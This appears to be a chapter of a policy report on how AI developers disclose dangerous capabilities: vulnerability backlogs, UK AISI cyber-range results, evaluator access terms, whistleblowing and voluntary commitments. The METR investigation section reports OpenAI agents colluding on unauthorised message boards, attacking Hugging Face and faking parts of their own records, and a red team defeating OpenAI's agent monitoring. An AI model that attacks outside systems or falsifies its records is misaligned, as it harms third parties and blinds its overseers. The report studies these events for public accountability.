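In May, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog of possible flaws. Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 of roughly 23,000 in about 60 days. By November, the number it had found but not reported had risen from about 21,400 to 32,900. The later count covers more models, but Anthropic was finding possible flaws faster than it reported them.

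Anthropic's early figures on severity also held up less well than readers might have expected. At launch, outside experts had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were high or critical. The two samples aren't directly comparable, but the launch post had used the 89% figure to suggest that there were more than a thousand further critical flaws. VulnCheck complained that Anthropic hadn't published how Claude rates severity.

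Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send vulnerability reports more slowly. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports, and to include a suggested patch where it can. Slower reporting eases the load on volunteers but leaves their users exposed for longer. The countdown to the disclosure deadline starts only when Anthropic sends a report, so a flaw waiting to be reported has no deadline, and the project's maintainer doesn't know about it. Someone else with a capable model could find it in the meantime.

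Anthropic and Project Zero have responded by shortening their deadlines. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for those of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, Project Zero now publishes after 90 days whether or not a patch exists, and will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Project Zero will apply the same deadline to every flaw because it thinks severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find one.

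Both argue that the old deadlines assumed a flaw could stay secret for months, and that models have made it much more likely that someone else will find the same flaw independently. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins replied in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". If a volunteer can repair two serious flaws a month and receives ten reports at once, four flaws will still be unrepaired when the details are published under a 90-day deadline, and eight under a 30-day deadline.

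Publishing details before a patch exists helps attackers, so a shorter deadline makes users safer only if it speeds up repairs enough or lets users protect themselves in other ways. A shorter deadline seems more likely to work on a large company that has been slow to assign staff than on an overworked volunteer. Anthropic allows exceptions, such as an extra 14 days for a maintainer who is making progress. In November it was also giving maintainers another 30 days on serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline.

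### What UK AISI published

In April, outsiders could also read the results of a government test of the model. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model had completed an exercise at that level before April 2025.

UK AISI also tested Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated network that the model could attack safely. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and UK AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, built around industrial equipment.

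UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step range three times. Ten attempts are too few to conclude with confidence that the two models differ on that range. A model with a true success rate of 45% would complete three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The result on the industrial range is better evidence of improvement, because no earlier model had completed it.

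Glasswing partners received the stronger version, according to The Decoder. The April results therefore understated the capabilities of the model they were using. Evaluators can't always avoid this, but they can state exactly which version they tested and publish new results when it changes, as UK AISI did.

UK AISI's April post gives success rates, the computing budget and comparisons with other models. It leaves out the prompts and how Mythos Preview carried out the attacks, and refers readers to a separate paper for more on the range. Leaving those details out seems reasonable, since they would be more useful to attackers than to most readers. UK AISI also disclosed that the range had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. But performance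 was still improving at the largest computing budget UK AISI tried, so an attacker with more money might do better.

### Could smaller models have found the same flaws?

Some specialists doubted that Mythos Preview was such a leap. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models, which anyone can download, could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, restricting a single model would do little to stop attackers from finding such flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed this claim along with the other public evidence.

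Recognising a flaw that has already been found is easier than finding it in a huge program, and a model that also flags a lot of harmless code is of limited use. AISLE could test only the small share of flaws that Anthropic had made public. Its result suggests that small models can do part of the work, but doesn't show that they could have replaced Mythos Preview.

Curl, a widely used program library, was a harder test because its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools. But after those earlier checks, there may have been little left to find.

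Other partners found far more. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded in May was 262% above its 2025 baseline. Epoch AI warns that this could partly reflect spending, since Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A fair test would give an old and a new model the same budget to search the same unexamined code, but Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough for the best models.

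The evidence on writing exploits is clearer. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. This matches the reason *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives for Anthropic's caution. The greatest concern was that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into complete attacks.

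The sceptics are probably right that earlier models could find many of these flaws, but Mythos Preview was probably much better at exploiting them, as Anthropic says. If so, keeping a flaw secret offers less protection than it used to, which is a reason to repair flaws faster. Restricting the model was still worthwhile, because it kept a much better tool for writing exploits away from most attackers for a while.

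### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI describes dangerous cyber abilities to the public mainly through the levels in its Preparedness Framework. In December 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that the company had warned that upcoming models might reach "High". At the start of September 2026, OpenAI rated the then-forthcoming GPT-6 Astra at the next level, "Critical", according to a September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure.

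The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explains that a model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. Defenders learned from the announced rating what kind of model to prepare for, and the announcement would have helped attackers very little because it didn't identify any flaw.

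Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available, and in May it wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model. OpenAI released Astra more widely but had it refuse advanced hacking requests. Approved defenders can apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which is still tightly restricted. Under Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders, Astra refused every task in a test of remote attacks, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

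On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical. OpenAI released it first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised attack testing. OpenAI reported 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* put the number of previously unknown Linux flaws at 588.

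News reports disagree on whether all of these flaws had patches by then. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, said they all did. ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with suggested patches, and that work on other fixes was continuing. This account is more specific and, with so many flaws, more plausible. If it is right, OpenAI told attackers that a named program contained serious unpatched flaws. Anthropic's ledger avoids this by withholding the program's name.

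### Choosing who gets the ability

Since October, Anthropic has also relied more on blocking particular uses. It merged Project Glasswing with an older scheme for security professionals and set up three tiers of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company tested Claude Opus 5.5 under these rules with 50 attempts at simulated multi-stage attacks.

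| Access | Who can apply | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Anyone | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Security teams, maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | Organisations that do authorised attack testing | 0 | 34 |

The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government vet these organisations together, but the government can overrule a company's choice of users. In June, the government used export controls to recall Mythos 5 worldwide three days after Anthropic released it to vetted defenders, according to a June issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026).

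Publishing results by tier is useful because it shows outsiders how much depends on the blocks. Opus 5.5 completed 68% of its attempts without the blocks. Epoch AI's review reports 29.2% for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. If the figures are comparable, a model on general sale had overtaken the restricted one within six months, and only the safeguards kept that ability from ordinary users.

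Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open models with the safeguards removed. This complaint is stronger for finding flaws, which small open models already seem fairly capable of doing, than for writing exploits, where the restricted models have had a clearer lead and a mistake in vetting would do more harm.

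## What may outside evaluators and employees say in public?

Outside evaluators often learn more about a model than they are free to publish, because developers usually ask them to keep what they learn confidential in return for early access. Employees know even more, but their contracts and their employer's review rules limit what they can say.

### What evaluators can see and must keep secret

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for evaluators. The levels cover what an evaluator can see, so a separate agreement has to settle what the evaluator can publish.

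| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Sending prompts and reading outputs | Minimal | A minor update |
| AL2 | A partial view of the model's internal workings | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including further training | Comprehensive | A release decision that depends on the results |

More access also gives evaluators more to leak. For example, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can help someone work out its size and design. An evaluator who can study the safety filters may learn how to get round them. Evaluators who work for several developers might also accidentally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and other safeguards that are routine in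 other industries.

They also list damage to a company's reputation as a risk if worrying behaviour by its model became public. This is a poor reason for secrecy, since evaluators are there to find such behaviour. But an agreement that covers all "confidential information" doesn't distinguish between an embarrassing result, a trade secret and a dangerous detail. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract whose terms can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

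Evaluators also have their own rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its outputs. Staff may not base comments about a company on non-public information. They can say that one model beat another in a published METR test, but they should avoid claims such as "no lab has anything close to this" except in official statements. They should also avoid confirming that METR has no access to a model, because people could work out by elimination which models it can access. METR's silence about a model is therefore not evidence that the model is safe.

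The worry about leaks has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and had probed its systems in May, without reaching the internal data they were after. METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) starts every project at the highest level of secrecy and requires a justification for lowering it. This resembles MIRI's 2018 policy, though Apollo also promises to communicate its findings truthfully to the public. Under an earlier version, Apollo's director made the decision in consultation with whoever had proposed the project, and Apollo promised to publish everything it considered safe.

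Apollo generally asks developers to pay a market rate for its work, but refuses payment that depends on the result and excludes staff with a financial interest in the company. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the developer's models. Either way, the evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to be invited back.

UK AISI also relies on companies' cooperation to test models before release. In February 2024, it said it would publish only a selection of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could game the tests. Its first major set of results, published that May, identified five models only by colours. By April 2026, it was naming Claude Mythos Preview and publishing the model's success rates within days of its announcement, which is far more useful to readers than results for an unnamed model.

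Evaluators with confidential access sometimes still criticize a company in public. In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's analysis of automated research, METR wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and framing, among other problems. METR (2026) had also read the full version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope.

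### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, is unusually open about the terms of the investigation.

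Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, after early drafts of their report raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

They could investigate seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid their actions. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations in an earlier post. OpenAI added the other, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI also chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

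Under those limits, METR could not assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were outside the scope.

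OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, and let them speak with nine researchers. The investigators could request more data but not retrieve it themselves. They also could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

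Without its second return visit, METR would have had to generalise from a sample chosen by OpenAI, the company under investigation. For the first two visits, METR worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

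OpenAI had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the broad scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them into the public version word for word. METR paraphrased some others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response.

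Readers' main protection is METR's statement at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes a redaction. One noted redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which the company removed as intellectual property. OpenAI called this model the "highly-persistent internal model", so a safety researcher would surely want to know early on how it became so persistent.

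METR admits that concern about future access also affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. It stands by its substantive conclusions. Few evaluators have been so frank about a pressure that all of them must feel, but readers still can't tell which passages METR softened.

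Time also limited the investigation. Three investigators had six days, which meant about 72 transcripts per person per day, and many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR did not notice the assistants lying, but it could not rule it out. It used about $400,000 worth of free computing on the analysis.

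Even so, the investigation found that roughly 700 agents had joined the attack and that some had worked out how to fake parts of their own records. OpenAI's right to redact evidently did not keep out the worst facts. The limits on the investigation's scope seem to have been worse for the public, because readers can see where something was redacted, but nobody can report on a question they had no permission to study.

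### Embedding evaluators inside companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed evaluators in the company, give them access comparable to an employee's, and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged to match him, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". At the end of the month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with an external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

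But in private negotiations, Reuters' sources said, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only the ability to redact confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

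By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. A week later it announced that six METR employees had company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator, with only METR in the highest. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

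| Arrangement | Access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio) | A narrow review, currently of the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can publicly dispute the redactions |
| Anthropic's highest tier (METR) | Similar to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Similar to the middle tier |
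| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only inside the company |

METR's terms at Anthropic are clearly better than those it had at OpenAI in August. OpenAI could remove anything non-public. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can also say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. In exchange, the six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR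 colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for competitors, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so.

Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. Without logs, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it, although readers may learn that it declined to confirm something.

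Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but argued that the arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. The pilots are short, the evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour in a single large training run, although METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asked for less than Altman had promised.

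Independence is a concern at both companies because each chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. At OpenAI, Goodfire's main audience will be the company's own researchers, so its role looks closer to consulting than auditing.

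Anthropic compares its system to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A more basic weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic can choose and dismiss its evaluators, which a bank can't do with its examiners.

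Still, evaluators are now publishing more often. METR's *Updates* lists reviews, dated 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. A METR employee and a Redwood employee also spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. Their results came out between the two reviews.

### What employees may say

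How much an evaluator knows depends on what employees tell it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report.

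Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence is confidential. The effect on other staff may be the same either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. If that fear is common, employees will be less willing to point embedded evaluators to the right files.

OpenAI had faced a related dispute two years earlier, in May 2024, when Vox reported that the company had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity was worth about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed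 by the clause, which he said he had not known about. The company then released former employees from the restriction, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

A clause like this can work without anyone enforcing it. Nobody knows how many former employees had something useful to say and kept quiet.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, nearly all of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to:

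- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- let staff discuss risks publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the most contentious. It would let an employee who decided that the internal process had failed release material the company considered secret. This is the unilateralist's curse again, since the most alarmed of several thousand employees could make the decision for everyone. But if employees can never go public, the company has little reason to take the internal process seriously.

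Companies have since accepted parts of the letter. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns or from disclosing that such terms existed. But in summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

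California turned some of these promises into law. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier model developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger, or from using contracts to stop them reporting it. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The law broadly defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform their directors every quarter.

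This partly answers the letter's complaint about existing law, because an employee can report a grave danger even if nobody has broken a rule. But the law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't cover reports to journalists, the public or outside evaluators. This law would therefore protect a biosecurity tester at an AI company who took an alarming result to the attorney general, but not one who gave the same result to METR without permission.

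### Research that companies hold back

Employees' research also goes through their employer's review before publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made this review stricter. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and said they had to persuade several staff members before publishing. One said the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like a hostile act. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked security papers and said it gave affected companies time to fix flaws before publication. DeepMind said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish and contribute to the wider research community.

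Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left that September, wrote in a parting message that his team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects, because it was putting the technology into the world. OpenAI told Wired that it had expanded its economic research and that the team's analysis was rigorous.

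Neither report shows that a company suppressed a test for a dangerous ability. DeepMind's embargo seems aimed mainly at competitors, and the dispute at OpenAI was about jobs and the economy. But both reports show how easily a review process can serve several purposes at once. When a manager delays a paper, its author may not know whether the concern is public safety, competition or bad publicity. People outside the company usually don't know that the paper exists.

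### When secrecy is worth it

Some confidentiality improves safety work. Companies wouldn't give evaluators their training records if competitors could read them a month later, and a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards is no less dangerous when an evaluator publishes it than when the company does. Staff also need to argue freely, and they would write down fewer half-formed doubts if their chat messages could end up in a published report. The private staff interviews that METR requested, as Reuters reported in October, could protect this candour while still letting the evaluator hear the doubts.

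These reasons justify withholding details for a limited time. They rarely justify withholding the conclusion that a model is dangerous, or the fact that an evaluator could not check something important. Cases are harder when the secret information is itself the evidence, as with the training of OpenAI's persistent model. A reasonable compromise in those cases is to let the evaluator see the information and tell the public how much it matters. METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to allowing this.

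Employees who speak out alone have no such compromise. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused the company of not developing AI responsibly. Salon quotes his warning that models would "soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". According to NDTV, he left before his equity had vested, which suggests that he was sincere. But his warning is a forecast, with no test results that anyone could check. Publishing internal results to support it might have exposed dangerous details and would have risked breaching his duty of confidentiality. He avoided both by giving only his opinion, which left readers to decide how far to trust his judgement.

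## What have companies promised to disclose, and have they done it?

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have signed several voluntary agreements to share what they know about their models' dangers. Some of the promises are to the public, and others are to governments or other developers. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document it promised, but usually only the company and the government agency involved know whether a promised private briefing took place.

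### Promises to the public

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include "publicly reporting their AI systems' capabilities, limitations, and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use", according to the official summary reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

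The full text is more demanding and calls for a report on every significant new model within scope. The report should include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The company decides what is responsible, and the text sets no deadline for the report.

Even the scope of the White House commitments is uncertain. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that it changed between the two rounds of signing. The July text covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The September text covered any model more powerful than its developer's previous best. Suppose the industry's best model scores 80 on some measure of ability, and a company whose best model scores 60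 releases one that scores 70. The company would have to report on the new model under the September wording but not under the July wording.

The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies followed them.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, include one promise with a deadline. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, developers that had not yet published a safety framework would do so before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Ten of the original sixteen were on METR's list of companies with a framework in December 2025. Unless METR overlooked a document, the other six broke the promise: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology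 Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

Some companies kept the promise only in part. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the commitments, signatories also agreed not to develop models whose risks they could not keep within acceptable limits. METR examined twelve frameworks and found conditions for halting development in eight, but none in those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

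The Seoul commitments are much vaguer about what else the public should be told. In ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, signatories promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the other commitments. They may withhold information if publishing it would "increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree out of proportion to the social benefit.

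An exception for information hazards is reasonable, but here the company decides what to withhold, and outsiders can't assess that decision because they can't see what was withheld. The clause also sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. A company could publish its test results a year after release and plausibly argue that it had kept its word.

### Promises to governments and competitors

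The Seoul commitments also ask companies to give trusted actors, such as their home governments, more detailed information that they can't publish. Companies only have to do this "as appropriate". Several had already gone further by promising governments access to the models themselves.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given UK AISI the agreed access. Cooperation then improved, and in October 2025 a minister told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a record of parliamentary answers.

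Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The institute said it would get access to "major new models" before and after their release. Outsiders don't know how the agreements define a major model or how long before release access must begin.

In August 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. But on 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to UK AISI first.

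The institute then reportedly did not get access to three more models, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had asked both firms not to share the models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

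It is hard to say whether either company broke a promise. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, wrote to MPs that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. He also wrote that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". Outsiders can't judge Anthropic's conduct without knowing whether those arrangements guarantee access to every model or only set out how testing works when a company offers one. A senior US official told Politico that it had been American policy to review models first "with every new frontier model that comes out". UK AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the American review may delay British access without always preventing it.

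Even Parliament had trouble finding out more. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons business committee, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked to meet the institute in July and still had no workable date. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that the committee needed the evidence to finish its inquiry.

Outsiders face this problem with any private promise. A government agency may test a model and say nothing about it, so its silence doesn't show that the company withheld access. Outsiders also can't work out what share of its models a company submits, because they may not know about all of them. The agency knows more, but complaining in public may lose it the goodwill it needs to get access to the next model. The public knows about Mythos 5.1 largely because journalists and MPs asked.

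Companies and agencies could make these promises easier to check without publishing any findings. For each model, they could state which agencies had access, from what date and for how long. This would give attackers almost no useful information, and the public could see when a government had only two days to test a model or didn't get to test it at all.

Promises between companies are at least as hard to verify. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to frontier AI. The members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or the Chinese developers, so a warning shared under the agreement could fail to reach some of the companies that needed it. The public would need at least a regular count of the warnings shared to know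 whether the agreement has any effect.

Competition law might also discourage companies from sharing information. US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption that would let AI companies tell each other about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. But according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company saw no need for an exemption and had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. If he is right, competition law would not excuse a failure by these companies to warn each other.

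The newest of these promises is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As the Associated Press and Forbes described it, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and has no legal force. These measures inform the public only if somebody publishes the results, since an auditor can report only to a board committee. The accord is too vague to judge as a promise of public disclosure. Apollo Research is to write two public reports about OpenAI under a separate agreement with the company.

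### The disputed releases

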